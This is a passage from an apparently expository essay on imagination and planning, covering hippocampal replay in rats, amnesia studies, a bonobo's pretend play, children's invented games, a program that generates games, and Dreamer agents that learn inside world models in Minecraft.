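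The decoded paths also resembled the route the rat was about to take much more closely than the one it had just taken. This was true in the first 19 trials, before the rat could have repeated any trip. It was also true when the rat went somewhere other than home, and the home well then appeared less in the paths. Pfeiffer and Foster had chosen where to put the milk, but the paths matched where the rat itself went next.

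This looks a lot like planning, but the evidence is correlational. The rat may have chosen its destination by some other means, with the sequence reflecting that choice. Pfeiffer and Foster cite experiments in which interrupting ripples in waking rats with electrical stimulation impaired working memory, which holds information for the task at hand, but spared reference memory, which holds what stays the same from day to day. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* fits this division. It reports that an animal can take a new route to a fixed goal even when its hippocampus is not working. A new route therefore does not prove that the rat consulted a decoded path. The case that it did is strongest when the goal keeps changing, like the home well.

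Other researchers disagree about how much replay concerns the future. In a 2021 seminar listed on World Wide's *memory storage* page, Anna Gillespie of the University of California, San Francisco, argued that it reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for the next choice. By contrast, *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* reports that sequences in the three seconds before an animal set off differed according to where it was about to go. Both could be right if the hippocampus produces sequences for more than one purpose, but then researchers can't assume that a single decoded path is a plan.

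*Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory and the Cognitive Map* presents a computer model that produces goal-directed sequences, including new ones over familiar ground, from a map of places and a memory of the goal. The model stores no individual routes. If rats work this way, their sequences are not edited copies of past journeys.

### An arm the rat had seen but not entered

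All the places in these experiments were familiar. *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* (Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the hippocampus could represent a path through a place where the rat had never been. The researchers recorded 212 place cells in four rats on a T-shaped track. Each rat ran 20 laps on the stem of the T, with bars at the end that let it see the two arms but not enter them. An experimenter then put rice at the end of one arm, in full view of the rat. After at least ten more minutes on the track, the rat rested for an hour or more in a separate enclosure. The researchers removed the bars only after this rest.

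They couldn't decode the resting activity in the usual way, because nobody knew yet which cells would fire where on the arms. They had to wait until the rat had run there before they could go back to the recordings and check how often the cells had already fired in the corresponding order or its reverse.

| Rest period | Arm | Bursts that matched | Share | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
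| Before the rat saw the track | later baited | 62 of 1,307 | 4.74% | 4.56% |
| Before the rat saw the track | never baited | 72 of 1,670 | 4.31% | 3.80% |
| After the rat saw the food | baited | 120 of 1,628 | 7.37% | 4.86% |
| After the rat saw the food | never baited | 73 of 1,657 | 4.41% | 4.22% |

Matches were clearly more frequent than chance only for the baited arm, and only after the rats had seen the food. The effect was small, about two and a half extra matches per hundred bursts, but a second analysis using all the spikes gave nearly the same figures. All four rats also turned towards the baited arm when the barrier came down, although the food was no longer there.

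This result goes further than Gupta's shortcut because the rat had not walked any part of the route. But the rat had looked at the arm for a long time, and the arm was the same kind of track as the stem, so the new element was the experience of moving along it.

The paper's reviewers doubted that the sequences were imagined trips to the food, because about as many ran in reverse as forwards. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues suggest that the rat might simulate a trip in one direction and learn from it in the other. They also offer a much more mundane explanation, that the cells may already have formed chains that tended to fire together, and one of these chains may have become linked to the arm with the food before one became linked to the other arm.

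This second explanation belongs to a dispute that began with Dragoi and Tonegawa's *Preplay of future place cell sequences by hippocampal cellular assemblies* (2011). *Is there a pilot in the brain?* summarises their claim that place cells fire in sequence for locations the animal has not yet experienced, which they called preplay. On their view, the hippocampus has ready-made sequences and assigns them to places as the animal encounters them. A match between resting activity and a later run would then not show that the animal had imagined anything, because the sequence would have existed before it was assigned to that place.

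Foster's laboratory tested the claim in 2015 by recording hundreds of place cells while rats slept and then explored several new tracks. The cells fired together in many bursts before the rats had seen the tracks, but the firing order did not match the order on later runs. In one check on more than 8,000 of these bursts, the median match strength was 0.35, compared with 0.36 for shuffled data. Proper sequences also failed to form when the rats explored under a drug that blocks a receptor involved in learning. The group concluded that the order is learned from experience.

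Ólafsdóttir and colleagues also found no preplay of the stem before their rats had seen it, although one of their tests came close. Their main result is compatible with both sides, because the rats in Foster's laboratory could not look at the new tracks before they slept. The dispute is partly about statistics, since the choice of method affects which bursts count as a match. If ready-made sequences are common, resting activity before a first visit is weak evidence of imagination. The goal effect would still need an explanation, which might be the rat's interest in one arm.

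### Moving through a virtual room without walking

Sequences that last a tenth of a second could occur without the rat controlling them. In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain–machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) tested whether rats can deliberately call up a distant place. They harnessed each rat on top of a large ball that worked as a treadmill, and surrounded the rat with a screen showing a virtual arena. For about 40 minutes the rat ran to one visible marker after another for a reward. They then trained a neural network on the recordings from this period to estimate the rat's virtual location from its place cells.

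The researchers then disconnected the treadmill. In this Jumper task, the display moved the rat ten times a second towards whatever place the network decoded from its hippocampal activity. The rat could reach the marker only if its cells fired as they would in places it had not yet reached. Three rats managed this, taking about 15 seconds per trial on average, compared with 7 seconds when they ran. Part of the difference came from delays in the decoding. The same movements would have taken much longer to reach randomly chosen markers, so the rats weren't succeeding by chance. In 10 of 161 trials, the rats reached the marker without moving the treadmill.

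In the Jedi task, the rat stayed at the centre of the arena, and its hippocampus controlled an object. To get the most reward, the rat had to move the object to the marker and keep it there. The rat kept the treadmill still for at least eight seconds on 38 occasions, and in 34 of them the object was approaching the marker or staying on it. The longest lasted 44 seconds.

A fourth rat failed at both tasks. The three that succeeded had not needed long training, which suggests they were using an ability they already had. However, the arena was familiar and the rats could see the marker, so the task required them to represent a known place rather than invent one. It is also unclear from the Jedi task whether a rat represented itself at the marker or only the object there.

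Coulter (2024) removed the visible marker and rewarded rats when their place cells represented a distant location that the experimenter had chosen but nothing in view indicated. *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, an earlier preprint, describes the same experiment. The rats learned to do this, and the activity often jumped straight to the target. But they had to discover by trial and error which activity earned the reward, so a sceptic could call this associative learning applied to the rat's own brain. It is hard to say whether that makes the act less deliberate, since people also learn which thoughts are useful from their results.

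Neither experiment shows that rats control replay. Lai and colleagues found that performance did not depend on the short bursts in which replay occurs, and they note that similar sequences occur in sleep. Their rats controlled slower activity, on a scale of seconds, which is closer to the time a person takes to picture a walk through a former office.

### Amnesia and imagined scenes

Because people can describe what they imagine, researchers can test whether imagining requires the hippocampus. In 2007 a team including Demis Hassabis, who later co-founded DeepMind and co-authored the T-track experiment, studied five patients with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus. The team asked them to imagine new experiences, such as lying on a beach in a tropical bay, and to describe them in as much detail as possible. Four of the five did much worse than healthy people of similar age and background.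 They could name things that belong on a beach but did not combine them into a scene with a layout. The fifth patient did well, possibly because some of his hippocampus still worked.

Larry Squire and his colleagues reported the opposite in 2010. They asked five patients with damage to the hippocampus, and one with much larger damage to the surrounding region, to describe past events and to imagine events that might plausibly happen to them soon. All six could imagine the future as well as healthy people. They had impaired memory for recent events but remembered the distant past normally. Squire's group concluded that imagining the future does not depend on the hippocampus.

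The two groups of patients may have had different injuries. Hassabis's patients may have done poorly because of damage elsewhere in the brain, and Squire's may have done well because some tissue survived. But surviving tissue is a less convincing explanation for the patient with the most damage, who also imagined the future normally.

The tasks differed too. Someone who has to imagine a plausible event next month can adapt an old memory or rely on general knowledge. A patient who remembers forty years of family birthdays can describe the next one in detail without constructing much. Squire's group also scored accounts by counting details, which doesn't show whether the details fit together in space, where Hassabis's patients had the most trouble. The difference in tasks seems to be the more promising explanation because it predicts that patients will struggle most with unfamiliar scenes that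 have a definite layout and least with variations on events they remember well. A direct test would give the same patients both kinds of task and score each account for both detail and spatial coherence.

In 2011 Elizabeth Race and two colleagues found that patients with damage to the same general region gave few details about both past and future events, but gave normal descriptions of pictures in front of them. Poor storytelling therefore probably doesn't explain the missing details.

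*Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation* describes healthy people navigating an abstract space made up of sequences of animals. Some pairs of sequences started with the same three animals and then separated, while others started differently and ended with the same three. Hippocampal activity at different moments was more alike in the pairs with a shared ending, as one would expect if the activity also concerned the steps ahead. If the hippocampus only recalled earlier steps, its activity should have been more alike in the pairs with a shared beginning.

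### Stored parts and new events

In 2007, the psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis to explain this overlap. It holds that remembering an event and imagining one draw on the same stored details and use many of the same processes to combine them. A person remembering last year's picnic reassembles it from stored elements, such as people, objects and places, rather than replaying a recording. Because these elements can be recombined, the person can also imagine a picnic that has never taken place.

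The hypothesis also explains some common memory errors. People transfer a detail from one event to another, and they sometimes come to believe that something they vividly imagined really happened. A system that stored complete recordings would make fewer of these mistakes, but it would be much worse at preparing for events that differ from earlier ones.

Squire's results are weaker evidence against this hypothesis than they first appear, because his patients had kept their old memories and could draw on them to imagine new events. Stronger evidence against it would be a person who had no memories of particular events but could still imagine new ones in rich detail.

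If Schacter and Addis are right, a representation can depend entirely on stored material without being a copy of anything stored. Every part of the imagined picnic may come from memory, and damage to memory may make it impossible to imagine, yet no memory contains that picnic. Likewise, a machine that learned everything from past data may not be limited to reproducing past states. To find out, we have to check whether it stores what it has learned in parts that it can separate and rearrange.

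But the hypothesis is about recombining remembered elements. It explains how the cook from the opening section could picture lentil soup with mint, but does little to explain how she came to think of microbes. None of the rat experiments required a new concept either, because even the arm the rats had not visited was more of the same kind of track.

### Whether a rat treats the path as a possibility

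A person who considers walking home through the park knows that she may not do it. She distinguishes the imagined walk from what is actually happening, compares it with taking the bus, and can reject it. Researchers can decode a rat's equivalent of the imagined walk from the firing of its place cells, but the firing does not show whether the rat regards the route as something that might happen. The same sequence could be a memory of having been there, a plan, or maintenance of the rat's spatial map that means nothing to the rat at that moment. Replay during sleep suggests that at least some sequences are unrelated to a current choice.

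Pfeiffer and Foster's rats could at least distinguish their current location from the home well. They ran to the well after a decoded path had ended there, which they would have had no reason to do if they had thought they were already there. Making this distinction doesn't amount to considering a possibility, because an animal can be drawn to a distant place without representing that it might go elsewhere instead.

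Activity at a fork in a maze is more suggestive. Pfeiffer and Foster cite earlier recordings in which place-cell activity swept ahead of a rat when it had to choose a path. Some researchers think that the rat evaluates its alternatives in this way. One could test this by detecting the sequences for one path as they begin and interrupting only those. If the rat compares the two paths, its choices should shift differently depending on whether the interrupted sequences were for a path that led to something good or something bad. Interrupting every ripple cannot show this, because it removes the sequences for both paths.

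## A bonobo's pretend juice, children's alternatives and the games people invent

Recordings from a rat's hippocampus don't show whether the rat knows that a trip is only a possibility. A child who pretends to drink tea from an empty toy cup does know that the tea is imaginary, since she doesn't complain that it is missing. Psychologists call her idea of the tea a secondary representation, meaning a representation of an unreal situation that she keeps separate from what she believes is real. Any agent that intends to build something new needs this separation, because if it believed that the thing it imagined already existed, it would see no reason to build it.

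### Juice that was not there

The best evidence that another species can form secondary representations comes from Kanzi, a bonobo who lived at a research centre in Iowa and died in March 2025. He communicated using a board of symbols, responded to spoken English and could answer a question by pointing, which apes seldom do. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye (2026) tested him at pretend juice parties like those psychologists held for children in the 1980s.

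Kanzi first had to point to whichever of two containers held real juice, and he did so correctly all 18 times. For the test, an experimenter set out two empty transparent cups, pretended to fill both from an empty jug, pretended to pour the contents of one back into the jug, and asked him where the juice was. He got no reward on these trials, whichever cup he chose.

Kanzi might have believed there really was juice in the cup. So in the second experiment, one cup held real juice and the experimenter pretended to fill an empty one next to it, then asked him which he wanted. The third experiment repeated the first with a pretend grape and two transparent jars. The trial counts come from Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (2026). The last column gives the probability of doing at least as well by tossing a coin.

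| Experiment | What counted as correct | Correct choices | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the cup still "holding" pretend juice | 34 of 50 | 0.8% |
| 2 | the cup with real juice | 14 of 18 | 1.5% |
| 3 | the jar still "holding" a pretend grape | 31 of 45 | 0.8% |

Kanzi was therefore probably not guessing all the time. *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents* reports that he had also kept track of real people and objects while they were out of sight. That is a different skill, because a hidden person really is behind the barrier, whereas Kanzi could see that both transparent cups were empty.

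Kanzi's scores were still modest. If he either followed the pretence or guessed, 68% correct means he followed it on about 36% of trials, since guesses on the other 64% would have been right half the time. Antonio Osuna Mascaró, who studies animal cognition in Vienna, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026) that he would expect such a score in a task where it is easy to get distracted. That may be right, but a weak grasp of the game could produce the same score.

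### Following a pretence and starting one

Daniel Povinelli, who had doubted that Mulcahy and Call's apes saved tools out of foresight, also has doubts about Kanzi. He thinks Kanzi may only have recognised which cup the researcher hadn't touched, according to Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?* Juan Carlos Gómez, a psychologist at the University of St Andrews, gave Science Media Centre Spain a similar explanation. Kanzi had learned to point to cups with something in them, so when two cups looked empty, he might have picked the one nobody had tipped out in case it held something he couldn't see. ScienceBlog's *The bonobo who can pretend* reports that the experimenters mixed in three rewarded trials for every pretend trial, which would have reinforced this habit.

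The choice between real and pretend juice does not rule this out, because an ape who suspects that an empty-looking cup might hold something will still prefer a cup with juice he can see. The grape experiment doesn't rule it out either, because it has the same structure as the first. A better control would be for the experimenter to pretend to fill both cups, then pick one up and put it down again without tipping it. An ape who was following the pretence would have no reason to favour either cup, since both would still be full in the pretence, whereas an ape who avoids handled cups would point to the one that wasn't picked up.

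Paul Harris, a psychologist at Harvard, makes a different objection. Two-year-olds routinely start pretending on their own, such as by drinking from empty cups, and he told Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* that it would be "a big leap" to treat Kanzi's performance as comparable. Kanzi followed a pretence that people had set up for him, and the experiments did not show that he could start one. *Can apes play pretend?* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that Michael Tomasello of Duke University also said he would need to see Kanzi pretend to pour. Neither objection rules out a secondary representation, since many people who can follow a story could not write one. But Harris's point is important for goals, because an agent that can only follow other people's scenarios depends on them to choose the scenario.

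In some anecdotes, apes start the pretence themselves. *Do Great Apes Use Iconic Gestures?* describes Viki, a chimpanzee who at 18 months pulled an imaginary toy by an imaginary rope and pretended that it had caught on the furniture. Koko, a gorilla, pretended at about the age of four to drink from a doll's cup, put the cup to the doll's mouth and then held it out to her caregiver. When Kanzi first met Bastos, he pointed to her and another scientist and then to the symbols for "chase" and "tickle". Bastos told Scientific American that he was highly entertained when the two of them acted it out. But nobody can now repeat these observations under controlled conditions, and Viki may have enjoyed the movement without picturing a toy.

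All three apes had also spent much of their lives with people. Bastos and Krupenye claim only that secondary representation is possible for "at least, an enculturated ape", meaning one raised in human culture. They also think the ability probably goes back 6 to 9 million years, to the last common ancestor of humans and other apes. This is a lot to infer from one animal, especially as training with symbols may have created the ability rather than revealed it. Bastos now wants to try the juice test on apes who have not spent their whole lives around people, according to Science News Explores' *A bonobo’s imaginary tea party hints that apes can pretend*. We would learn much more from that than from further argument about Kanzi.

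### One ball and two exits

Everyone at a tea party knows that the pretend juice will never become real. Planning is harder in one way, because a planner often has to consider several futures, any of which may happen. In 2016 Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf published a simple test of this ability. The experimenter drops an item into the top of a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and it comes out of the left or right exit with equal probability. Someone who understands that either could happen should put a hand under each exit to catch the item.

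*Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare* lists the advantages of the task. It needs hardly any verbal instruction, so it works for apes and for children from any culture. Covering the second exit takes almost no effort, and both outcomes are too likely to ignore.

Four-year-olds cover both exits on the first trial and keep doing so. Two-year-olds rarely do it on the first trial. Some learn to after several attempts, and some of those later go back to covering one. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, which summarizes these findings, reports that non-human primates also don't cover both exits on the first trial, though certain individuals learn to do it fairly consistently. The elephants did about as well as two-year-olds. The first trial is the most informative because an animal that covers both exits on its twentieth trial may just have learned that two hands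 catch the item more often than one. Learning this can take a while, since one hand already catches it half the time.

Failure is harder to interpret. *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare* points out that a two-year-old may have trouble preparing for more than one event. Such a child would fail even if two balls were certain to come out, one from each exit, so uncertainty may not be the cause of the failure.

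In 2023 Jan Engelmann and colleagues published evidence that chimpanzees do better than the earlier tube experiment had suggested. The chimpanzees had a piece of food on each of two platforms and could lose one to a stone that fell through a tube. They seemed to prepare for two possibilities, since they protected both pieces more often when the tube had an exit above each platform than when it had a single exit above one of them.

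In a comment, *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, Redshaw and Suddendorf argue that the chimpanzees need not have thought "the stone may take the left piece or the right piece". They may have thought only "I want the left piece and the right piece", and an exit pointing at each piece would have drawn attention to both. In other experiments, chimpanzees who could have only one of two rewards sometimes pointed to both. The original tube test avoids this problem because there is only one reward. In *Invited Reply*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024) agree that there is no straightforward litmus test for this ability in animals that can't talk. The critics seem to be right about this set-up, although their alternative explanation doesn't show that chimpanzees lack the ability.

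Even four-year-olds may not understand that one possibility can rule out another. To cover both exits, a child only has to see that the ball could come out of either, not that it can't come out of both. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* describes a test of this with two pairs of cups and one sticker hidden in each pair. A sock puppet guesses first, and on half the trials it finds a sticker. The other cup in that pair must then be empty, so the child should choose from the other pair. Children do not reliably do so until they are five.

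### Goals that nobody needs

In all these tests, an adult chose the goal. Children also choose their own goals, and many of their choices look like a waste of effort. The psychologists Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz found that four- and five-year-olds act efficiently when they have to fetch or find something, but go to unnecessary effort when they do the same thing in play. A child who would normally walk straight across the room to fetch a pencil may hop there when playing, or avoid the cracks between the floorboards.

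Chu and Schulz think this may help children learn in the long run. A made-up problem gives a child something definite to work on, and the ideas she has along the way may be useful even if the goal is not. Adults invent such problems too. One of Chu's examples is Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space in a supermarket car park.

Wild and the hopping child may both be maximising fun, but each needed a rule for what counts as success. Fun alone does not determine whether to hop or skip, or when one has finished with a car park. In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Gureckis (2024) make the related argument that reward maximisation seems insufficient as a definition of a goal, both for people who give goals to machines and for agents that propose their own tasks.

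### A game written as a program

To study such rules, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, asked each participant to invent a game in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects. The game had to be for one player, use only what was in the room and include a way of scoring. The researchers translated the 98 usable games by hand into a small programming language. Each program describes what the player has to do and how many points it earns, and can also describe how to set up the room and when the game ends.

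Davidson and colleagues' 2024 preprint includes the code for part of one participant's game, in which the player throws a ball into a bin from the rug. It has three conditions, which must come true in this order:

1. The player is on the rug and holding a ball. In code, this is `(once (and (on rug agent) (agent_holds ?b)))`, where `?b` stands for the ball.
2. The player is no longer holding the ball, and the ball is moving.
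3. The ball has stopped moving and is in the bin.

Suppose each success earns one point. The program then checks the conditions at each moment in a recording of the player's actions.

| Moment | Player on rug | Holding ball | Ball moving | Ball in bin | Condition met | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | no | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | no | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no | 2 | 0 |
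| 4 | yes | no | no | yes | 3 | 1 |

If the ball rolls under the bed, the third condition is never met and the player gets nothing. She also gets nothing if she picks up the ball next to the bin and drops it in, because she never held it on the rug. Another participant's game, however, required the player to stand next to the bin. Both games end with a ball at rest in the bin, so a reward based only on the final state would be the same for both. The two rooms in the opening section posed the same problem, because the reward there had to depend on an earlier turn. The program solves it by keeping track of which conditions the player has already met.

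The games mostly recombined common elements. People threw balls and stacked blocks, and nobody proposed stacking balls. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 different structures in the programs, ignoring which objects filled them. The five most common structures made up 47.5% of all occurrences, but half of the 126 appeared only once. So people mostly reused common structures and occasionally added an unusual one. The method may understate how unusual some people's games were, since the researchers left out two as too complex to model, including one that referred to the experiment's own interface and controls.

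The participants invented games because the researchers paid them to, not on their own initiative. But each of them chose what would count as doing well in their game, and most then tried to do well by that standard. According to the preprint, 56 of the 98 carried out every part of their own game, at least as the program recorded it.

### Inventing games automatically

Davidson and colleagues also built a program that generates new games. It first needs a way to tell a sensible game from nonsense. The researchers described each game g by 89 features, such as its length and whether players had ever managed the actions it calls for. The program multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a fitness score f(g). To learn the weights, it compares each human game with 1,024 damaged versions, in which random code has replaced part of the original. Training reduces the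 quantity

L = −log[ e^f(human) / (e^f(human) + sum of e^f(damaged)) ]

If there is one damaged version and it scores the same as the human game, L is −log(1/2), or 0.69. If the human game scores two points higher, L falls to 0.13. Training to reduce L therefore raises the scores of human games relative to the damaged ones.

The generator then searches for games with high scores. It starts from random programs, changes them or splices two together, and files the results in an archive of 2,000 cells. Each cell is for a different type of game, defined by features such as how many kinds of throwing or stacking it involves. A new game goes into its cell if the cell is empty or the game scores higher than the one already there. This stops the search from filling up with copies of a single good game. The 98 human games occupied only 47 of the cells, so nearly all the cells were for types of game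 that no participant had invented.

One hundred people then rated games from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. "Matched" games came from the same cells as human games, and "unmatched" games came from cells with no human games. These are the average ratings.

| Quality | Human games | Matched games | Unmatched games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
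| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

The matched games did about as well as the human ones, with no statistically significant differences. They were also not just copies. One gives the player 30 seconds to land dodgeballs on the top shelf, while its human counterpart involves bouncing a ball off a wall and catching it.

Davidson and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they call the matched games indistinguishable from human ones. The raters agreed only weakly with one another, so the study could easily have missed a small difference. They also read every game as a description that the language model GPT-4 wrote from its code, which may have hidden oddities in the generated games and quirks in the human ones.

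The generator did worse when its games were unlike the human examples, even though the researchers had excluded the ten unmatched games with the lowest fitness scores. In one unmatched game, the player throws golf balls into a bin and stacks blocks, but loses four points for each golf ball that lands in the bin. In another, the score for dodgeballs in the bin is multiplied by the number of credit cards or CDs also in it. Each part of these games makes sense, but it is hard to see why anyone would want to play them.

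Games with higher fitness scores also tended to get lower ratings for creativity. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the score favours the most typical games, such as simple ball-throwing. This is a serious limitation for a machine that is supposed to invent goals, because the score steers it towards what people have already done.

### From a pretence to a standard of success

To follow a pretence, an agent must keep one unreal situation separate from the real one, and someone else can supply the unreal one. If Bastos and Krupenye are right, Kanzi could do this, though he was pointing to familiar things in a game they had designed. To prepare for alternatives, an agent must keep at least two situations in mind, treat each as something that may really happen, and let both affect what it does now. Children can pretend by the age of two but don't usually cover both exits until they are four,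 which suggests that preparing for alternatives takes more than a stronger ability to pretend. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the two-year gap is only rough evidence.

Inventing a goal differs from picturing a situation because it adds a rule that separates success from failure. Anyone can picture a ball in a bin without deciding whether it matters where the thrower stood. Davidson's generator produces such rules without needing to pretend or to prepare for an uncertain future, so a machine need not acquire these abilities in the same order as a child.

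However, the generator never plays its games, so it isn't affected by whether they are good or pointless. A child who decides to hop across the room has to do the hopping. Davidson and colleagues suggest that future versions could also rate goals by curiosity or by how much an agent learns from pursuing them. A goal's value would then depend partly on the agent pursuing it.

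## Dreamer: an agent that learns inside its own predictions

Davidson's program invents games but never plays them. Dreamer, a series of agents from researchers at Google DeepMind, practises for a goal that its designers give it, in situations that it predicts instead of experiencing. This is usually what AI researchers mean when they say that an agent imagines.

The predictions come from a world model, a learned model of how the environment changes in response to actions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses "trajectory" for a sequence of events in the real environment and "rollout" for a sequence that a world model produces. In a rollout, the agent passes through predicted states and collects predicted rewards without acting in the real environment. Glukhov's inventor imagines a trajectory absent from any training data, so we need to know how far Dreamer's rollouts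 can depart from its training data and still be right.

### From a screen image to a trained policy

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. It has three neural networks. The world model predicts what will happen, the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a state, and the actor chooses actions. The actor is the agent's policy, meaning its rule for what to do in each state. Training repeats five steps:

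1. Encode. The world model compresses an observation, such as a screen image, into a short code. It combines the code with a running memory of what came before, and together they form the state.
2. Learn to predict. From the memory and the latest action, the world model predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. Training on stored play brings these predictions closer to what happened. The model also has to reconstruct the original image from the state, which discourages it from discarding useful information.
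3. Imagine. Starting from a moment in stored play, the actor picks an action and the world model predicts the next state and reward. The actor then picks again, and so on for 16 steps.
4. Train the policy. The critic learns to predict how much reward the rollouts bring. An action becomes more likely if it led to more than the critic expected, and less likely if it led to less.
5. Act. The actor plays the real game, and its new experience goes into the store.

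The actor maximises the return, which is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

R_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + ...

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that in a three-step rollout the agent walks up to a tree, hits it and gets wood. The rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. Working backwards:

- R_3 = 1
- R_2 = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
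- R_1 = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

Walking up to the tree brings no immediate reward, but it has a value of 0.81 because of the reward that follows. If the critic's estimate had been only 0.5, training would make the agent more likely to walk up to trees.

A rollout can stop before the reward arrives. If this one stopped when the agent reached the third state, and the critic valued that state at 1, the first step would still be worth 0.81. DreamerV3 depends heavily on the critic's estimates because it imagines only 16 steps ahead, which is 0.8 seconds in the video game Minecraft at 20 steps a second. Its actual discount factor is 0.997, so a reward loses half its value when it is 231 steps, or just under 12 seconds, away.

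The critic therefore does much the same job as the learned values in Lind's simulated ravens. Those ravens had to go through each step to learn its value, but Dreamer can also learn from steps it has only predicted.

DreamerV3 doesn't look ahead when it chooses a real action. The actor picks an action that training has made likely in the current state. Dreamer imagines between actions, somewhat like a rat's replay at rest, and these rollouts guide its behaviour only by training the actor. Marx's architect, by contrast, consults the imagined building while he works.

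### Diamonds from scratch

Minecraft players dig up materials in a world of blocks and combine them into tools. To get a diamond, a player has to obtain 12 items in turn, including planks, a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe, a furnace and an iron pickaxe. The game generates a new world for each episode, so an agent can't memorise where the diamonds are. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond.

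Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 on this task ten times, without any recordings of human play. It found diamonds in all ten runs within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of game time. Agents trained with three other reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow, found none, although some got as far as the iron pickaxe. Hafner estimates that Dreamer needs about nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, according to Scientific American. The researchers made the game easier than it is for people by making blocks break faster and letting the agent craft an item with a single command.

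Silver and colleagues left open how far an agent's predictions can reach beyond its experience. DreamerV3 probably can't find its first diamond by imagining it. Its reward predictor learns from rewards the agent has received, and before the first diamond, its stored experience contains no reward for one. The actor has to find the first diamond by trying things out, helped by some randomness in its choices and the skill it has gained at reaching the earlier items. After that, rollouts can help it get diamonds more reliably.

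The world model depends much less on reward. In one test on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues prevented errors in predicting reward and value from shaping the model's states. In another, they did the same with errors in reconstructing images. The agent's performance depended mostly on the reconstruction errors. Dreamer therefore learns how its surroundings work largely by trying to represent them, whatever task its designers have set.

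### Learning from recordings alone

DreamerV3 could correct its predictions by playing. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, which learned Minecraft without ever practising in the game. It learned from 2,541 hours of video of people OpenAI had paid to play, with a record of every key press and mouse movement.

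Training had three phases. First, the world model learned to predict the video, given the players' actions. The researchers then trained it to predict what a player would do on a given task and when the reward would come, which gave the agent a policy that copied people. Finally, reinforcement learning improved the policy using imagined rollouts, each starting from a moment in the recordings.

The researchers then put the agent into 1,000 new Minecraft worlds for an hour each. They compared it with VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that had learned to imitate 270,000 hours of online video, and with three imitation-trained agents of their own. One started from scratch, one from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, and one from Dreamer 4's world model. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item.

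| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from the world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The last two rows are the most informative because both agents had the same world model and the same recordings, but only Dreamer 4 also trained on imagined rollouts. Dreamer 4 got diamonds in 7 episodes, and the other agent got none. If the two were equally good, the chance of all seven successes going to Dreamer 4 would be 1 in 128. The iron pickaxe is better evidence. Dreamer 4 made it about 290 times and the other agent 169 times, and Dreamer 4 was also faster, taking 13.3 minutes on average compared with 17.0. So practice inside predictions can improve an agent that never practises in the real game.

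The result is still compatible with Silver and colleagues' view that an agent studying fixed records can solve only problems that the records already largely solve. Players in the recordings had mined diamonds, and the researchers used those events to teach the agent when to expect a reward. Dreamer 4 falls between Glukhov's categories of improvement and invention because it learned from sequences of events that nobody had recorded, but used them to get better at something the recordings already showed people doing.

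### Known actions in a place seen only on video

To check the world model itself, Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside it. The model generated the screen in response to the player's keys and mouse, and the player tried 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player could complete 14 in Dreamer 4's model, 5 in the larger version of a rival model, Oasis, and none in another, Lucid. When the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, large structures that nobody had built soon appeared. People who place a few blocks often go on to build something, so Oasis may have been predicting what usually comes next in such videos rather than what this player's actions would cause.

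Dreamer 4's model takes only the last 9.6 seconds into account, and in its predictions, items in the player's inventory sometimes wrongly change into other items.

A more direct test of how far the model generalizes beyond its data used three regions of Minecraft. Most play takes place in the Overworld, which has forests, deserts and oceans. The Nether is full of lava and red blocks, and the End has yellow blocks and black towers. The researchers trained a model on video from all three regions but included the players' actions only for the Overworld. They then tested how well it predicted the effects of actions in the Nether and the End. On a scale where 0% is the score of a model trained without any actions and 100% is the score of one trained with all of them, it scored 76% on one measure of image accuracy and 80% on another.

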